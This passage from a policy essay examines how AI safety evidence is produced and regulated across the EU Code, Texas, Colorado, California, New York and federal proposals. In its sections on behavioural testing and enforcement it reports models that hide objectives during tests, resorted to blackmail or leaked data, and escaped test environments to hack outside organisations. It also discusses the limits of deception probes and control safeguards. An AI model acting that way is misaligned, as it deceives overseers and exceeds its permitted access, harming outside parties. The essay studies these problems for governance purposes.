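s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w.

A model with a safety score of 70 and a capability score of 60 gets 70 if w, the weight given to capability, is 0, but about 53 if w is 0.5. There is a good argument for lowering the scores of more capable models, since they can do more damage when they misbehave, but there is no technical way to decide how large w should be.

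In a small survey, 20 of 21 users felt they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 felt they understood what the scores did not represent. Regulators and journalists could also easily miss what a company's own results do not represent.

### Why a good test result may prove little

Better benchmarks would not remove a deeper problem with this kind of evidence. In Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*|

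The central argument is that tests of behaviour can't establish that a model lacks a hidden objective, because a model that hides its objective during testing gives the same answers as a model without one.

A short calculation shows how much depends on whether the model can recognise a test. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model has a hidden objective, and a model without one always passes. If the tests would expose a hidden objective 80 per cent of the time, a clean result reduces the suspicion to

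(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2 per cent.

If the model usually recognises the tests and behaves well, so that the tests would expose it only 5 per cent of the time, the same clean result leaves the suspicion at about 9.5 per cent. The evaluator has learned almost nothing, and may not know which of the two situations applies. Seth and Sankarapu cite some experimental support for this concern: models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked data when their goals conflicted with their instructions, and distinguished between tests and real use.

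The argument applies only to some claims. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for measuring bias, robustness and narrow abilities. A model that breaks into 46 practice networks has shown that it can do so, but if a model breaks into none, it may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to bring it out. The evidence is therefore stronger when a company concludes that a model has reached one of the Code's capability tiers than when it concludes that the model hasn't.

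Better elicitation is the most direct response, but it reveals more about a model's abilities than its motives, because a model can demonstrate its full abilities while concealing what it would choose to do.

### How much outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators could also find more if companies gave them more access. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the word. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and links each to a term in the Code.

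| Level | What evaluators get | Term in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's answers, and minimal information about it | Best practice | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| 2 | Limited access to the model's internal workings, and substantial information | State of the art | A significant jump in abilities |
| 3 | Full access to the internal workings, including further training, and comprehensive information | More innovative | A step change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

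Short testing periods also limit outside evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, far less than the 20 business days the Code gives as an example. The model came out in September 2025, after the Code's duties had begun to apply. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators in a few recent cases have had more time, as well as access to the model's written reasoning.

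Companies have legitimate reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators deep access, since an evaluator could leak trade secrets or misuse a version of the model without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly control these risks with restricted interfaces, confidentiality agreements and supervised visits, as other industries do. If the AI Office adopted their proposed access levels unchanged, however, a company could defend giving evaluators only the model's answers as "best practice", even though Charnock and colleagues consider today's access too limited. They acknowledge that the standards may change over time.

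### Evidence from inside the model

Full access would let evaluators look for signs of deception that don't appear in a model's answers. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical test that researchers train to recognise a pattern in the model's internal calculations. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes detected 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones.

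Even with those impressive figures, the probe would produce many false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose a model gives a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive. A probe that catches 95 per cent of deceptive responses would flag 95 of them, along with about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Investigators could still use the alarms to decide where to look. It is also unclear whether a probe trained on staged deception would detect unstaged deception in a newer model.

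Seth and Sankarapu don't think such methods can close the gap yet. They want laws to limit how much weight behavioural tests can carry, and they propose a trial in which companies add internal evidence to the access they already voluntarily give evaluators. That seems sensible, because requiring probes now would risk locking in an immature method as the accepted one.

An assurance case can avoid the need to determine a model's motives. The company assumes that the model might have bad intentions and argues that limited permissions, monitoring and security would still prevent it from causing a disaster. Under METR's template, a company makes a case of this kind and gets approval from a governance board and an outside organisation before using a model that could greatly speed up AI research. The argument depends on these safeguards working, and in the summer of 2026 two signatories found that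 theirs had not.

### Enforcement since August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. These incidents show that collecting safety evidence can itself be dangerous. Testers learn most about a model's abilities when it has powerful tools and few safeguards, but such a model can also do the most damage if it escapes.

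The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It had said it preferred to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use formal powers if these didn't resolve its concerns, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 companies later that month. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler.

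The Commission's tone then hardened. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told the companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Office's questions covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

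In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. Uuk reports that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. A company that has broken the rules could be fined up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

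The AI Act may not cover the incidents. It exempts research, and lawyers doubt that it applies to models that escape during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code is clearer than the Act here, because signatories agree to base decisions about both developing and releasing a model on whether the risk is acceptable. But the Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office may have little power over the stage at which companies produce much of their safety evidence.

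The civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain made a broader complaint in the November open letter to EU leaders, arguing that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, including how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found.

The complaint describes the Code fairly, since companies choose their own tests, set their own thresholds and write their own reports. But the law lets the AI Office check their work by demanding access to a model, and it lets the Office order a company to reduce a risk, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Using these powers requires staff who can run the tests. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the safety unit at just over 40 people, and Fortune (2026)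 reported in July that the Office as a whole was adding 38. Even if all 38 joined the safety unit, it would probably still have fewer than the 100 people the Code's chairs had asked for.

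## American AI laws: named standards and published frameworks

The EU's AI Office can at least compare a company's evidence with one detailed text, the Code. No US federal law provides an equivalent, but states have tried two approaches. Texas, and for a while Colorado, named an outside standard and offered a defence to firms that followed it. California and New York require each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework.

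### The NIST defence in Texas

The named standard comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes standards but doesn't regulate AI companies. Its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A 2024 supplement, the Generative AI Profile, lists the risks of programs that produce text or images and suggests what to do about each. Both documents are voluntary, and neither sets pass marks.

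The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent. A company escapes liability if it discovers the violation through feedback, testing or an internal review, or by following a state agency's guidelines. Only the internal review route depends on NIST's Generative AI Profile. The review counts if the company "substantially complies" with the latest version of the profile or with another recognised framework.

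The statute's wording protects a company that follows the NIST framework only if the company also found the violation. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, instead lists the NIST clause as a separate safe harbour, as if following the framework were enough. A company that found the violation by red-teaming doesn't need to follow the framework at all. Read literally, the statute might even protect a company that learned of the violation from the complaint that started the case, since feedback from anyone "who believes a violation has occurred" counts, though a court may well refuse to go that far.

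So the NIST defence is a weak incentive. An accused company can first deny intent. The attorney general then can't sue if, within 60 days of receiving notice, the company cures the violation, documents the cure and changes its policies. If the company still needs a defence, a log of red-team tests is probably easier to keep than a file covering a whole framework.

The clause is also vague. The Texas law covers almost any AI system, but the Profile it names is about generative AI. A company whose system only scores people would probably have to rely on another "recognized" framework, such as NIST's general one or ISO/IEC 42001, and the law doesn't specify whose recognition counts. It also doesn't specify how many of a voluntary document's suggestions a company may skip and still comply "substantially", so a court would decide that after the fact.

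Because the Texas law refers to the most recent version of NIST's framework, it avoids the kind of delay that kept the medical device risk standard off the EU's list for 29 months. But the clause has no transition period, so a company's file could go out of date on the day NIST publishes a revision. And because NIST is a federal agency, a political change in Washington can change what a company must do to defend itself under the Texas law, without a vote in Texas. In July 2025, for example, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

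### Colorado repealed its defence before anyone could use it

Colorado's 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discriminatory outcomes. Those using AI for important decisions also had to run a risk management programme and assess the AI's impact every year. *Colorado 2024 SB205 Amended* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) gave a defence to a company that had discovered and cured a violation, if it also complied with the latest NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with another recognised framework at least as strict as the law. The attorney general could designate further frameworks. The company had to prove that it qualified for the defence.

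This was much closer to the accepted routes in aviation and European product law, because it had an equivalence test and let an official add to the list. It never applied to anyone. The legislature postponed the law to June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

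The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* does not offer a legal defence for following NIST guidance. Developers must describe a system's intended uses, the categories of its training data and its known limitations to the businesses that use it. Those businesses must tell people when AI influences an important decision about them, and explain the AI's role if the decision is unfavourable. Both must keep records, such as version numbers and change logs, for three years. Complying with these requirements is not a defence to a claim under any other law.

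Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* argues that losing the defences is less significant than it appears. Companies do have less to defend against now that the duty of care is gone. For safety evidence, though, losing the impact assessment matters more. Rice (2026), in *SB 189*, lists it among the duties that disappeared. The old law might have tied companies to one framework's idea of a good assessment, but the new one doesn't require them to test for discrimination at all. Whether they do now depends on how much they fear a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

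### A complaint about a rental program

In a hypothetical case, a Texas company sells a program that scores apartment rental applicants. A rejected applicant complains on the attorney general's website that the program marks down anyone who fills in the form in Spanish. The attorney general can then demand descriptions of the program's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs, along with its performance measures, known limitations and monitoring.

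Two months earlier, the company's own review had found that the program approved 1,950 of 3,000 applications in English (65 per cent) but 225 of 500 in Spanish (45 per cent). The reviewers then found a message in which a manager told the engineers to use the form's language to screen out immigrants. That message is evidence of intent, so the company needs a defence.

| What the company has to show | Records it needs | How the defence could fail |
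|---|---|---|
| It had an internal review process | The written procedure, the reviewers' names, reports of earlier reviews | Somebody wrote the procedure after the complaint |
| The review discovered the violation | A dated report with the approval rates and the manager's message | The report mentions the gap but not the reason for it |
| It substantially complied with a recognised framework | A list matching each relevant suggestion to a document, with reasons for any it skipped, and the framework's version | A newer version exists, or the company skipped the suggestions on bias |
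| The figures are reliable | The test data, and the exact version of the program | The company overwrote the old version |

The second row is the hardest because in Texas the violation is the intent. A company that measured approval rates perfectly but never asked why they differed may not have discovered a violation.

Suppose the company removes the language field and the rates become 64 and 58 per cent. The remaining gap might come from differences in income or from another hidden proxy for origin. A company that took the framework seriously would find out which, but it has little reason to do so under the Texas law, because a gap without intent isn't a violation. Colorado's repealed defence would also have required the company to prove that it had fixed the problem, and to keep evidence that it complied with ISO/IEC 42001 as well as the NIST framework.

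### California: held to its own promises

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) concerns catastrophic risk, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people. Its main duties apply to developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards they apply, outside assessment, and the risks of using a model internally.

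One of the ten is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The company has to describe its approach to these standards, but the law doesn't name a particular one or make following one sufficient. California has therefore not created an accepted route for assessing risk. It does accept a system card as a format for a company's report on a new model.

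The report must summarise the company's risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. If it redacts part of a published document, it must keep the full text for five years. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. A company that breaks its own framework violates the law.

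That last rule makes the published promises binding, but it also gives companies a legal reason to write vague ones. Suppose one company promises to test every model on 100 simulated cyberattacks before release and to hold back any model that succeeds at half or more. Another promises to "evaluate cyber capabilities as appropriate". If neither runs any tests, the first has clearly broken the law, while the second can argue about what was appropriate.

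The law does not prescribe a method. A company can replace a weak test with a better one at any time, but it can weaken its framework just as easily. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new text and a justification. The main check on weakening is therefore whether anyone reads the justification and objects.

### New York: the same design with a rule-writer

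When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

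New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026)). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also write rules, and this difference matters more for safety evidence. If the office specified what an adequate framework contains, companies would have a strong reason to produce exactly that. Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch".

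None of this will happen quickly. The office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026)). The attorney general, who enforces part of the law, announced a separate AI unit in November (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

| Law | Evidence the firm must hold | Who judges it | If the standard is vague or changes |
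|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Proof that its own review found the violation, and a file on the framework | The attorney general, then a court | The latest version applies, and a court decides what "substantially" means |
| Colorado, 2024 (repealed) | Proof that it found and cured the violation, and files on NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | The attorney general, then a court | The latest NIST version applies, and the attorney general could designate other frameworks |
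| California | A published framework, a report on each model, and records showing that it kept its promises | The attorney general, then a court | The company chooses its own terms and justifies material changes |
| New York | Broadly the same, plus registration | The new office and the attorney general | The office can write rules |

### When a federal rule counts in California

SB 53 contains one officially accepted compliance route, and law firms describe its scope differently. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) presents it as a safe harbour for companies that follow federal rules at least as strict as "the standards under SB 53", which suggests that a federal rule could replace the whole law. Morrison Foerster links it only to reporting critical safety incidents.

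The text supports the narrow reading, that a federal rule can stand in only for California's incident-reporting requirements. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and if it is meant to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that declares its intention to use the designated rule then counts as complying with "this section", which covers incident reporting. The duties to publish a framework and to report on each model are in a different section, so a developer cannot meet them this way.

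Once a company has chosen this route, breaking the federal rule violates California's law, even if the federal text is only guidance. The Office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule becomes too weak, which protects against an outdated route better than anything in the Texas law. But the federal rule need not require reports to California, so the state could miss incidents that companies report only to the federal government. New York's office can also approve federal alternatives for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk.

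The reports will cover less than their name suggests, because most of California's definitions of a critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would probably have counted only if OpenAI's models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, had done so outside a test designed to provoke this, and had done so in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

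### Private auditors whose approval brings protection

California's law relies on companies to describe their own work, and a company can mention outside evaluators without having used many. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 so that enough auditors would exist by then. The enacted law does not require these audits.

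Some proposals would offer companies legal protection to encourage them to undergo audits. California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI systems. Certified developers would have a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a similar system in which governments decide what results they want and license private regulators, which compete to achieve them.

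The argument for competition among auditors is that it gives them a reason to invent better tests. Under most accepted routes, the sponsor of a new method pays to prove it equivalent to the old one and gets little in return. In a competitive market, an auditor that found dangerous flaws at lower cost than its rivals could sell its services to every developer. Several methods could also be in use at once, which would let a regulator compare them.

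However, the developer wants the certificate, and it chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that finds fewer problems may therefore win more customers.

Shopping around can do harm even if every auditor is honest and equally strict. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that any auditor has an 80 per cent chance of finding. A single audit passes the model 20 per cent of the time. If the developer can hire five auditors and show only the best report, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one misses the flaw is

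1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent.

Making developers disclose every audit they commission would largely deal with this, but not with auditors who are lenient on purpose.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This seems necessary if certificates bring legal protection, since otherwise a lenient auditor could hand out that protection while other people bear the consequences. But a body that approves standards can also keep them from changing, and the researchers acknowledge that auditing could become a checkbox exercise or fall behind the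 industry.

Part of their answer is to standardise how much confidence an audit provides and leave the choice of tests to the auditor. They define four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors need more confidential information, rely less on what the company says and examine the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

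A law could refer to these levels without naming any tests, which should make it slower to go out of date. But if a legislature gave legal protection for an AAL-1 audit, it would reward the best companies for what they already do and give them little reason to let auditors see more. Brundage and colleagues also propose that findings lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. A legal defence based on those findings ought to lapse too, or a developer could keep its protection after changing the model.

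They propose "targeted safe harbors" for researchers and auditors who test systems in good faith, but no liability shield for audited companies. They would instead use insurance and government purchasing to persuade developers. Those incentives are weaker than immunity from lawsuits, but they preserve an injured person's right to sue.

### The White House accord and three bills in Congress

The federal government is also turning to outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of every kind. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31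 December. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The accord doesn't create an accepted route, because there is no underlying legal requirement that companies must show they meet. The minimum standards could still become an accepted route if a later law, a government contract or a court adopted them. They might also count as a "nationally recognized" framework in Texas. Companies have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the auditors' first plans may reflect what their clients already do. Whoever writes the standards may then find it easiest to accept those plans.

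On 4 December, Congress was considering three major AI proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so companies would still need their safety evidence for California and New York.

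| Proposal | Main feature | Would it create an accepted route? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Not directly, though companies might treat the regulator's evaluations as one |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Probably in practice, once the regulator has shown what evidence it approves |
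| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Probably not at first, since the evaluators could choose and change the tests |

The MONITOR Act would change the safety evidence companies produce the most. A developer that needs permission to release a model has a strong incentive to copy the last successful application, as makers of triage software seem to have done. The regulator could reduce this copying by publishing its reasons for each approval and listing the tests it no longer finds convincing.

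Under the SAFE AI Act, a developer could pass every government test and still have to pay damages if its model harmed someone. That liability would give it a reason to look for dangers the evaluators had missed, unless Congress later added a defence for companies that passed. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and by then the accord's auditors would have been working for well over a year.
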